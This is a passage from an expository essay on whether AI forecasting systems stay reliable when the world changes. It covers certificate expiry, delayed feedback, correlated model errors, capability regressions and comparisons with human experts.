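An expiry date takes effect even if nobody detects a change. If breaks come once a decade on average, the chance of one occurring before the certificate expires is 26% for a three-year term and about 10% for a one-year term. A shorter term also limits how long people go on trusting a system after a break, but they are still exposed until the certificate expires, even if the break comes the day after it is issued.

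An assumption about drift can give a certificate a more principled expiry date. In the earlier example, a system with 90% past accuracy had a guaranteed floor of about 82% for the next month, and drift could lower that floor by half a percentage point a month. If a user needs at least 80% accuracy, the certificate should last four months, provided there is no abrupt break.

Brecker and colleagues argue against giving AI certificates a fixed term regardless of the system. Data-protection certificates in the European Union, for example, can last three years, with yearly checks, if the system doesn't change substantially. For an AI forecaster, that condition doesn't account for changes in the world. The 26 AI developers, auditors and researchers interviewed by Brecker and colleagues reported that certificates can become invalid even when nobody touches the system. Brecker and colleagues propose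 basing validity on continuous monitoring of the system's inputs and surroundings. But their interviewees warned that monitoring tools are expensive, cover only some kinds of failure, and typically detect a deviation only after it has occurred.

### When feedback comes too late

Forecasting further ahead delays every form of adaptation because the outcomes arrive later. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if outcomes arrive *τ* steps after the forecasts, adaptive conformal inference splits into *τ* separate sequences, each updated using only its own share of the outcomes. With the step size of 0.05 used above, 1,000 daily forecasts made one day ahead have a miss rate within 1.9 percentage points of the target. For forecasts made 30 days ahead, the limit is 30 times as large, or 57 points, which is too loose to be useful. A system that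 issues monthly conflict forecasts three years ahead would run 36 such sequences, and each would be updated only once every three years.

How much a delay matters depends on how long past errors stay informative, so El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by that length of time, or memory. A ten-day delay does little harm if the pattern of errors lasts for months, but if the pattern lasts only a few days, the outcomes may be useless by the time they arrive. In simulations where errors faded at a steady rate, this ratio explained the method's performance well. It explained overall performance less well when the process switched between regimes, and a single abrupt shift has no steady memory to measure.

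The length of a regime matters for the same reason. EpiEvolve's test had four changes in 81 weeks, so a system that took two weeks to recover spent about 8 of those weeks recovering, and a system that took five weeks spent about 20. If variants had replaced one another every three weeks, the slower system would never have finished recovering.

Anyone who relies on a guarantee about averages also assumes that later successes can make up for earlier failures. This is reasonable for Instacart, where a wrong prediction means a customer misses one item, but not for hurricanes, because ten unnecessary evacuations do not make up for a necessary one that a city failed to order. LTCM's positions might have recovered if the fund had been able to hold them, but it ran out of capital first.

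The property company Zillow used an algorithm to value houses and then bought them, but it could learn whether it had paid too much only when it sold them. The algorithm kept overestimating values as the market changed. Brecker and colleagues report that Zillow noticed the drift late, lost $304 million and closed its house-buying business in November 2021. A better warning system would have helped, but Zillow would still have owned the houses it had already bought. Before relying on monitoring instead of a certificate, a user therefore needs to work out how much the system could lose between a change and the first reliable warning, and limit the system's decisions to keep that loss bearable.

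## Does the problem count against AI more than against human experts?

An organisation that stops trusting an AI forecaster usually has to trust people instead, and their records also come from a world that may have changed. Whether changes in the world favour people over the AI depends on what someone claims about the AI.

### Three claims about new situations

A good record can lead people to make three different claims, and each needs a further premise.

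| Claim about new situations | What it needs besides the record |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: the system will still be accurate | New cases resemble the old ones in whatever affects its errors |
| Advantage: it will do better than the people available | The change doesn't hurt it so much more than it hurts people that its lead disappears |
| Deference: people can safely act on its forecasts without checking them | The remaining errors are tolerable, and checks wouldn't catch enough of them to be worthwhile |

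Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the available people answer 80% correctly. If reviewers checked the AI's answers, they would reverse a third of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. Then the world changes, and the AI, the people and the reviewers all get worse.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80% | 55% |
| AI alone | 90% | 60% |
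| AI with reviewers | 89% | 70% |

The accuracy claim has failed, but the advantage claim still holds. The deference claim looked right before the change, when checking did slightly more harm than good. Afterwards, checking removes about a quarter of the AI's errors, even though the reviewers forecast worse than the AI. (This assumes that they stay equally good at spotting its mistakes, which a change could also affect.)

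How much to defer to a forecaster also depends on how bad the errors can be. *The Probability Conflation* argues that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the methods used to assess tail risk, the risk of rare but extreme losses. A forecaster who correctly gives a flood a 2% chance may still not know whether it would destroy ten houses or ten thousand.

### Experts face the same change

A good defence of the advantage claim is that people do badly in these domains too. Before the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He and Dan Gardner report in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same.

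How the experts thought mattered more than their qualifications or access to secret information. Those who applied one big idea to everything, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than random guessing. Those he called foxes, who drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves, sometimes narrowly beat the simple rules. Formal statistical models beat everyone, but Gardner and Tetlock, with Long-Term Capital Management in mind, warn that even sophisticated algorithms tend to work well for a time and then fail.

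People can also make the error that critics expect of AI. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American spy planes stayed away from Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* uses this human error as a warning about systems trained on historical data.

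Tetlock's average expert is easy to beat, however. A system could do it by extending trends consistently, without foreseeing a single break. The best people do better, as the superforecasters later showed on shorter-term questions. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5 to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Human expertise can therefore improve forecasts even over decades, at least on some questions.

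Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment and Gary Klein for studying skilled professionals such as firefighters, but in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain stable links between cues and outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill can meet both conditions, but someone who picks individual shares or makes long-term political forecasts generally can't. The 2024 results on nuclear weapons suggest that this view is slightly too pessimistic about politics.

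Both conditions apply equally to machines. If the links between cues and outcomes change, neither a person nor an AI can rely on the old ones. Kahneman and Klein think algorithms do better than people where the links are weak but stable, because algorithms apply them consistently. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which algorithms did better than professionals in 63 and worse in only 8. But an algorithm will apply a link just as consistently after the link no longer holds, and Kahneman and Klein advise using algorithms only where changing conditions are unlikely to make them obsolete.

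Good professionals can sometimes recognise that a case fits no familiar pattern, which is the best reason to keep a person involved, especially since the weather model trained without the strongest storms gave no sign that its forecasts were unreliable. But Kahneman and Klein found that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuitions are right. They also note that people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, so a human check may catch fewer errors than planned.

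### When everyone relies on the same model

Suppose 100 hospitals face the same surges in patients. If each has its own planner, who independently misses one surge in five, about 20 hospitals run short each time and can send patients to the other 80. If they all rely on one AI that misses one surge in ten, fewer hospitals run short on average, 10 per surge. But whenever the AI misses a surge, all 100 run short at once and have nowhere to send patients.

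Each hospital improved its own forecasts by switching to the AI. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan with the same structure. A shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

Using several models may not restore independence. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while other research typically finds 0.1 to 0.3 between people. But forecasters' errors can also be correlated because the same outcomes surprised them. Two forecasters who independently answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would always be the same.

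Multiple-choice questions give a cleaner test because two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models using questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

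Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-examined these data and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they also found that when all the models in a sample are alike, this method can make a shared blind spot look like a hard question. The hospitals would run short either way, but the distinction is essential to the comparison with people, because if a surge was hard for anyone to foresee, human planners would have missed it together too.

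Users can recover some independence by choosing models that differ from one another. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Excluding Grok 4, only the third most accurate model, lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because other models could replace them. The sample is small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

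Shared error is therefore a disadvantage of AI where one system dominates, but less clearly so where the alternative is human experts who read the same news and learned the same methods. The funds that lost money together in August 2007, for example, had designed their strategies separately.

### When the record belongs to an earlier version

When a new system takes over an old one's name, as happens with the Metaculus bots, users may assume that it is at least as good. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested up to 30 language models and found that this assumption is often false for forecasts of series that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly turn, as epidemics and housing bubbles do.

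One test used measles cases in US states from 1928 to 1962. Models with more general ability tended to make better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones twenty weeks ahead, with rank correlations between ability and accuracy of 0.64 and −0.41. In simulated epidemics, the correlation was −0.62. It was +0.61 when growth was steady instead of accelerating but ended in the same kind of drop.

The more capable models seem to have detected the accelerating growth and then relied on it too much, so the tops of their forecast ranges were far above the actual values. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but followed the trend anyway, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

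An ordinary benchmark could miss this. One model might forecast up to 5,000 cases and another up to 5 million, but if both give a 90% chance of more than 1,000, a yes-or-no question about that threshold can't separate them. In a simulated strategy game, the more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse at forecasting amounts far ahead. An upgrade could therefore improve a system's published record while making its forecasts worse at the next structural break.

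Merrill and colleagues compared models only with one another, so people might have done no better. Most of the real series were also ones the researchers knew had turned. When the researchers named the country and start date of COVID-19 data, the more capable models did better again, though possibly because they had memorized what happened.

AI models are also replaced so often that evaluators have little time to score any one version's longer forecasts. Human forecasters change their methods too, but rarely all at once. But a developer can run the old and new versions of a model on the same live questions, which is impossible with an expert who has retired.

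### More history and faster updates

If breaks come once a decade on average, as assumed earlier, a person with a 40-year career lives through about four, while a language model can learn from written accounts of hundreds. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) lists this breadth and the ability to update quickly on new information as two structural advantages that AI may have over people.

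AI models have read widely about past crises, but reading about a crisis is different from forecasting one and then getting feedback. Most accounts of past crises come from people who already knew how they ended. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, models had the relevant history but didn't use it well. They could identify the hyperinflations in 46 of 48 checks, yet the more capable models still forecast worse than the less capable ones, even when told what the data were.

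AI also has a potential advantage in speed that it doesn't fully realize in practice. It can revise thousands of forecasts overnight, which no team of people could do. But *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models typically changed their forecasts too little after new evidence, and did so inconsistently. Newer systems may do better. Keeping notes on its own mistakes helped EpiEvolve recover faster in a replayed pandemic. Speed is a strong advantage when informative news arrives daily, but a weak one when years pass between outcomes.

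### Why chess and Go say little about war

People who expect AI to outperform experts everywhere often point to its past successes. Astral Codex Ten lists chess, Go and protein folding as domains where AI has vastly surpassed people. The rules of the games and the physics of proteins stay fixed, and people can check the results. Mathematical proofs can also be checked, and correct ones stay correct.

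These features make superhuman skill easier to build and to prove. Suppose AI were superhuman in 50 fields with fixed rules and 50 changing ones, but evaluators could prove it in only 90% of the fixed fields and 10% of the changing ones. Their list of proven cases would have 45 fixed fields and 5 changing ones. The list would look similar if AI were superhuman in only a few changing fields and evaluators recognised all of them. Evaluators couldn't tell from the list alone which was true, so a long run of victories in games is weak evidence about war, and the shortage of proven victories in changing fields counts only weakly against AI.

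Kahneman and Klein describe chess as one of the few activities in which a master never faces a genuinely new challenge. Hurricane forecasting is a better precedent for a changing world, but the physics of storms doesn't change.

### Is there room above the best people?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will pull far ahead of people in forecasting at all. Their argument, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, runs as follows:

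1. AI far outperforms people only where human limitations, such as slow calculation in chess, matter a great deal.
2. In many other tasks, most of the remaining error is irreducible, because the events themselves are partly random.
3. Trained people are already close to that limit in geopolitical forecasting.
4. So AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people there, particularly teams with simple automated tools.

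They admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities. This makes the prediction hard to test, since someone defending it could attribute a small AI lead to poor human calibration.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI will forecast far better than top humans. A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and others found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for example with salary caps that keep teams evenly matched. Even so, the market's gain over the model was half as large as the gain from knowing the two teams' past results.

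He also points out that sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while the professionals on Metaculus beat it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitics. This shows that geopolitical questions are more predictable than sport, but much of that predictability may come from easy questions. If half of a contest's questions are 99% certain and the rest are coin tosses, a forecaster with no special insight beats the constant 50% by 0.12. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how much of the uncertainty in harder questions an AI could remove.

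Alexander then estimates possible ceilings on a scale where random guessing scores −20, professionals about 35 and perfect foresight 100. He uses two of his analogies with earlier advances to put the ceiling for AI at 56 and 65. But in both cases he assumes that AI will bring another advance of similar size, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

Earlier guesses about the ceiling give some support to Alexander. In 2011 Gardner and Tetlock thought that expertise beyond the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers added little. The superforecasters' later record suggests that there was more room for improvement, but it doesn't show that another large gain is possible. AI and top humans performed roughly equally in the 2026 contests, which fits both views, because we would expect that result if both had reached a limit or, for a while, if AI were on its way to surpassing people.

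Irreducible error also depends on what a forecaster knows. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) defines it as the uncertainty that no better model can reduce given a particular set of information, so more information can reduce it. Before the invasion of Ukraine, American officials had less irreducible error than outside analysts because they had seen Russia's plans. An AI that reads far more than any team could therefore beat people who make the best possible use of what they have read, unless the missing facts are secret or don't exist yet.

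### Unpredictable is different from changing

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, that would not settle whether a record survives change. Nobody can predict the winning numbers in a fair lottery, but anyone can certify the odds. A process can be easy or hard to predict whether or not it changes:

| | Stable | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to predict | Eclipses | Whether a shop will have toilet paper, until a pandemic |
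| Hard to predict | Lottery numbers | The outbreak of wars |

The Brier score separates the two problems. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

No one with the same information can reduce the first term. The second is the penalty for using the wrong probability. A forecaster who says 50% for a fair coin scores 0.25, no better than someone who knows nothing about the coin, but can promise the same score next year.

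Now suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster correctly says so. The expected score is an excellent 0.01. If a change raises the chance to 50% and the forecast stays at 1%, the score becomes

0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49.

About half of this comes from events becoming harder to predict, which affects people and AI alike. The other half comes from using an outdated probability, which a forecaster who noticed the change could avoid.

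High irreducible error threatens the claim that AI has an advantage over human experts more than the claim that AI is accurate. It leaves room for only a small lead, which even a small change can eliminate.

The timing of the comparison also matters. In calm periods, people and AI may both be close to the limit of achievable accuracy, with little difference between them. Just after a break, both may be using outdated probabilities, so whichever corrects them sooner could gain a large advantage for a few weeks.
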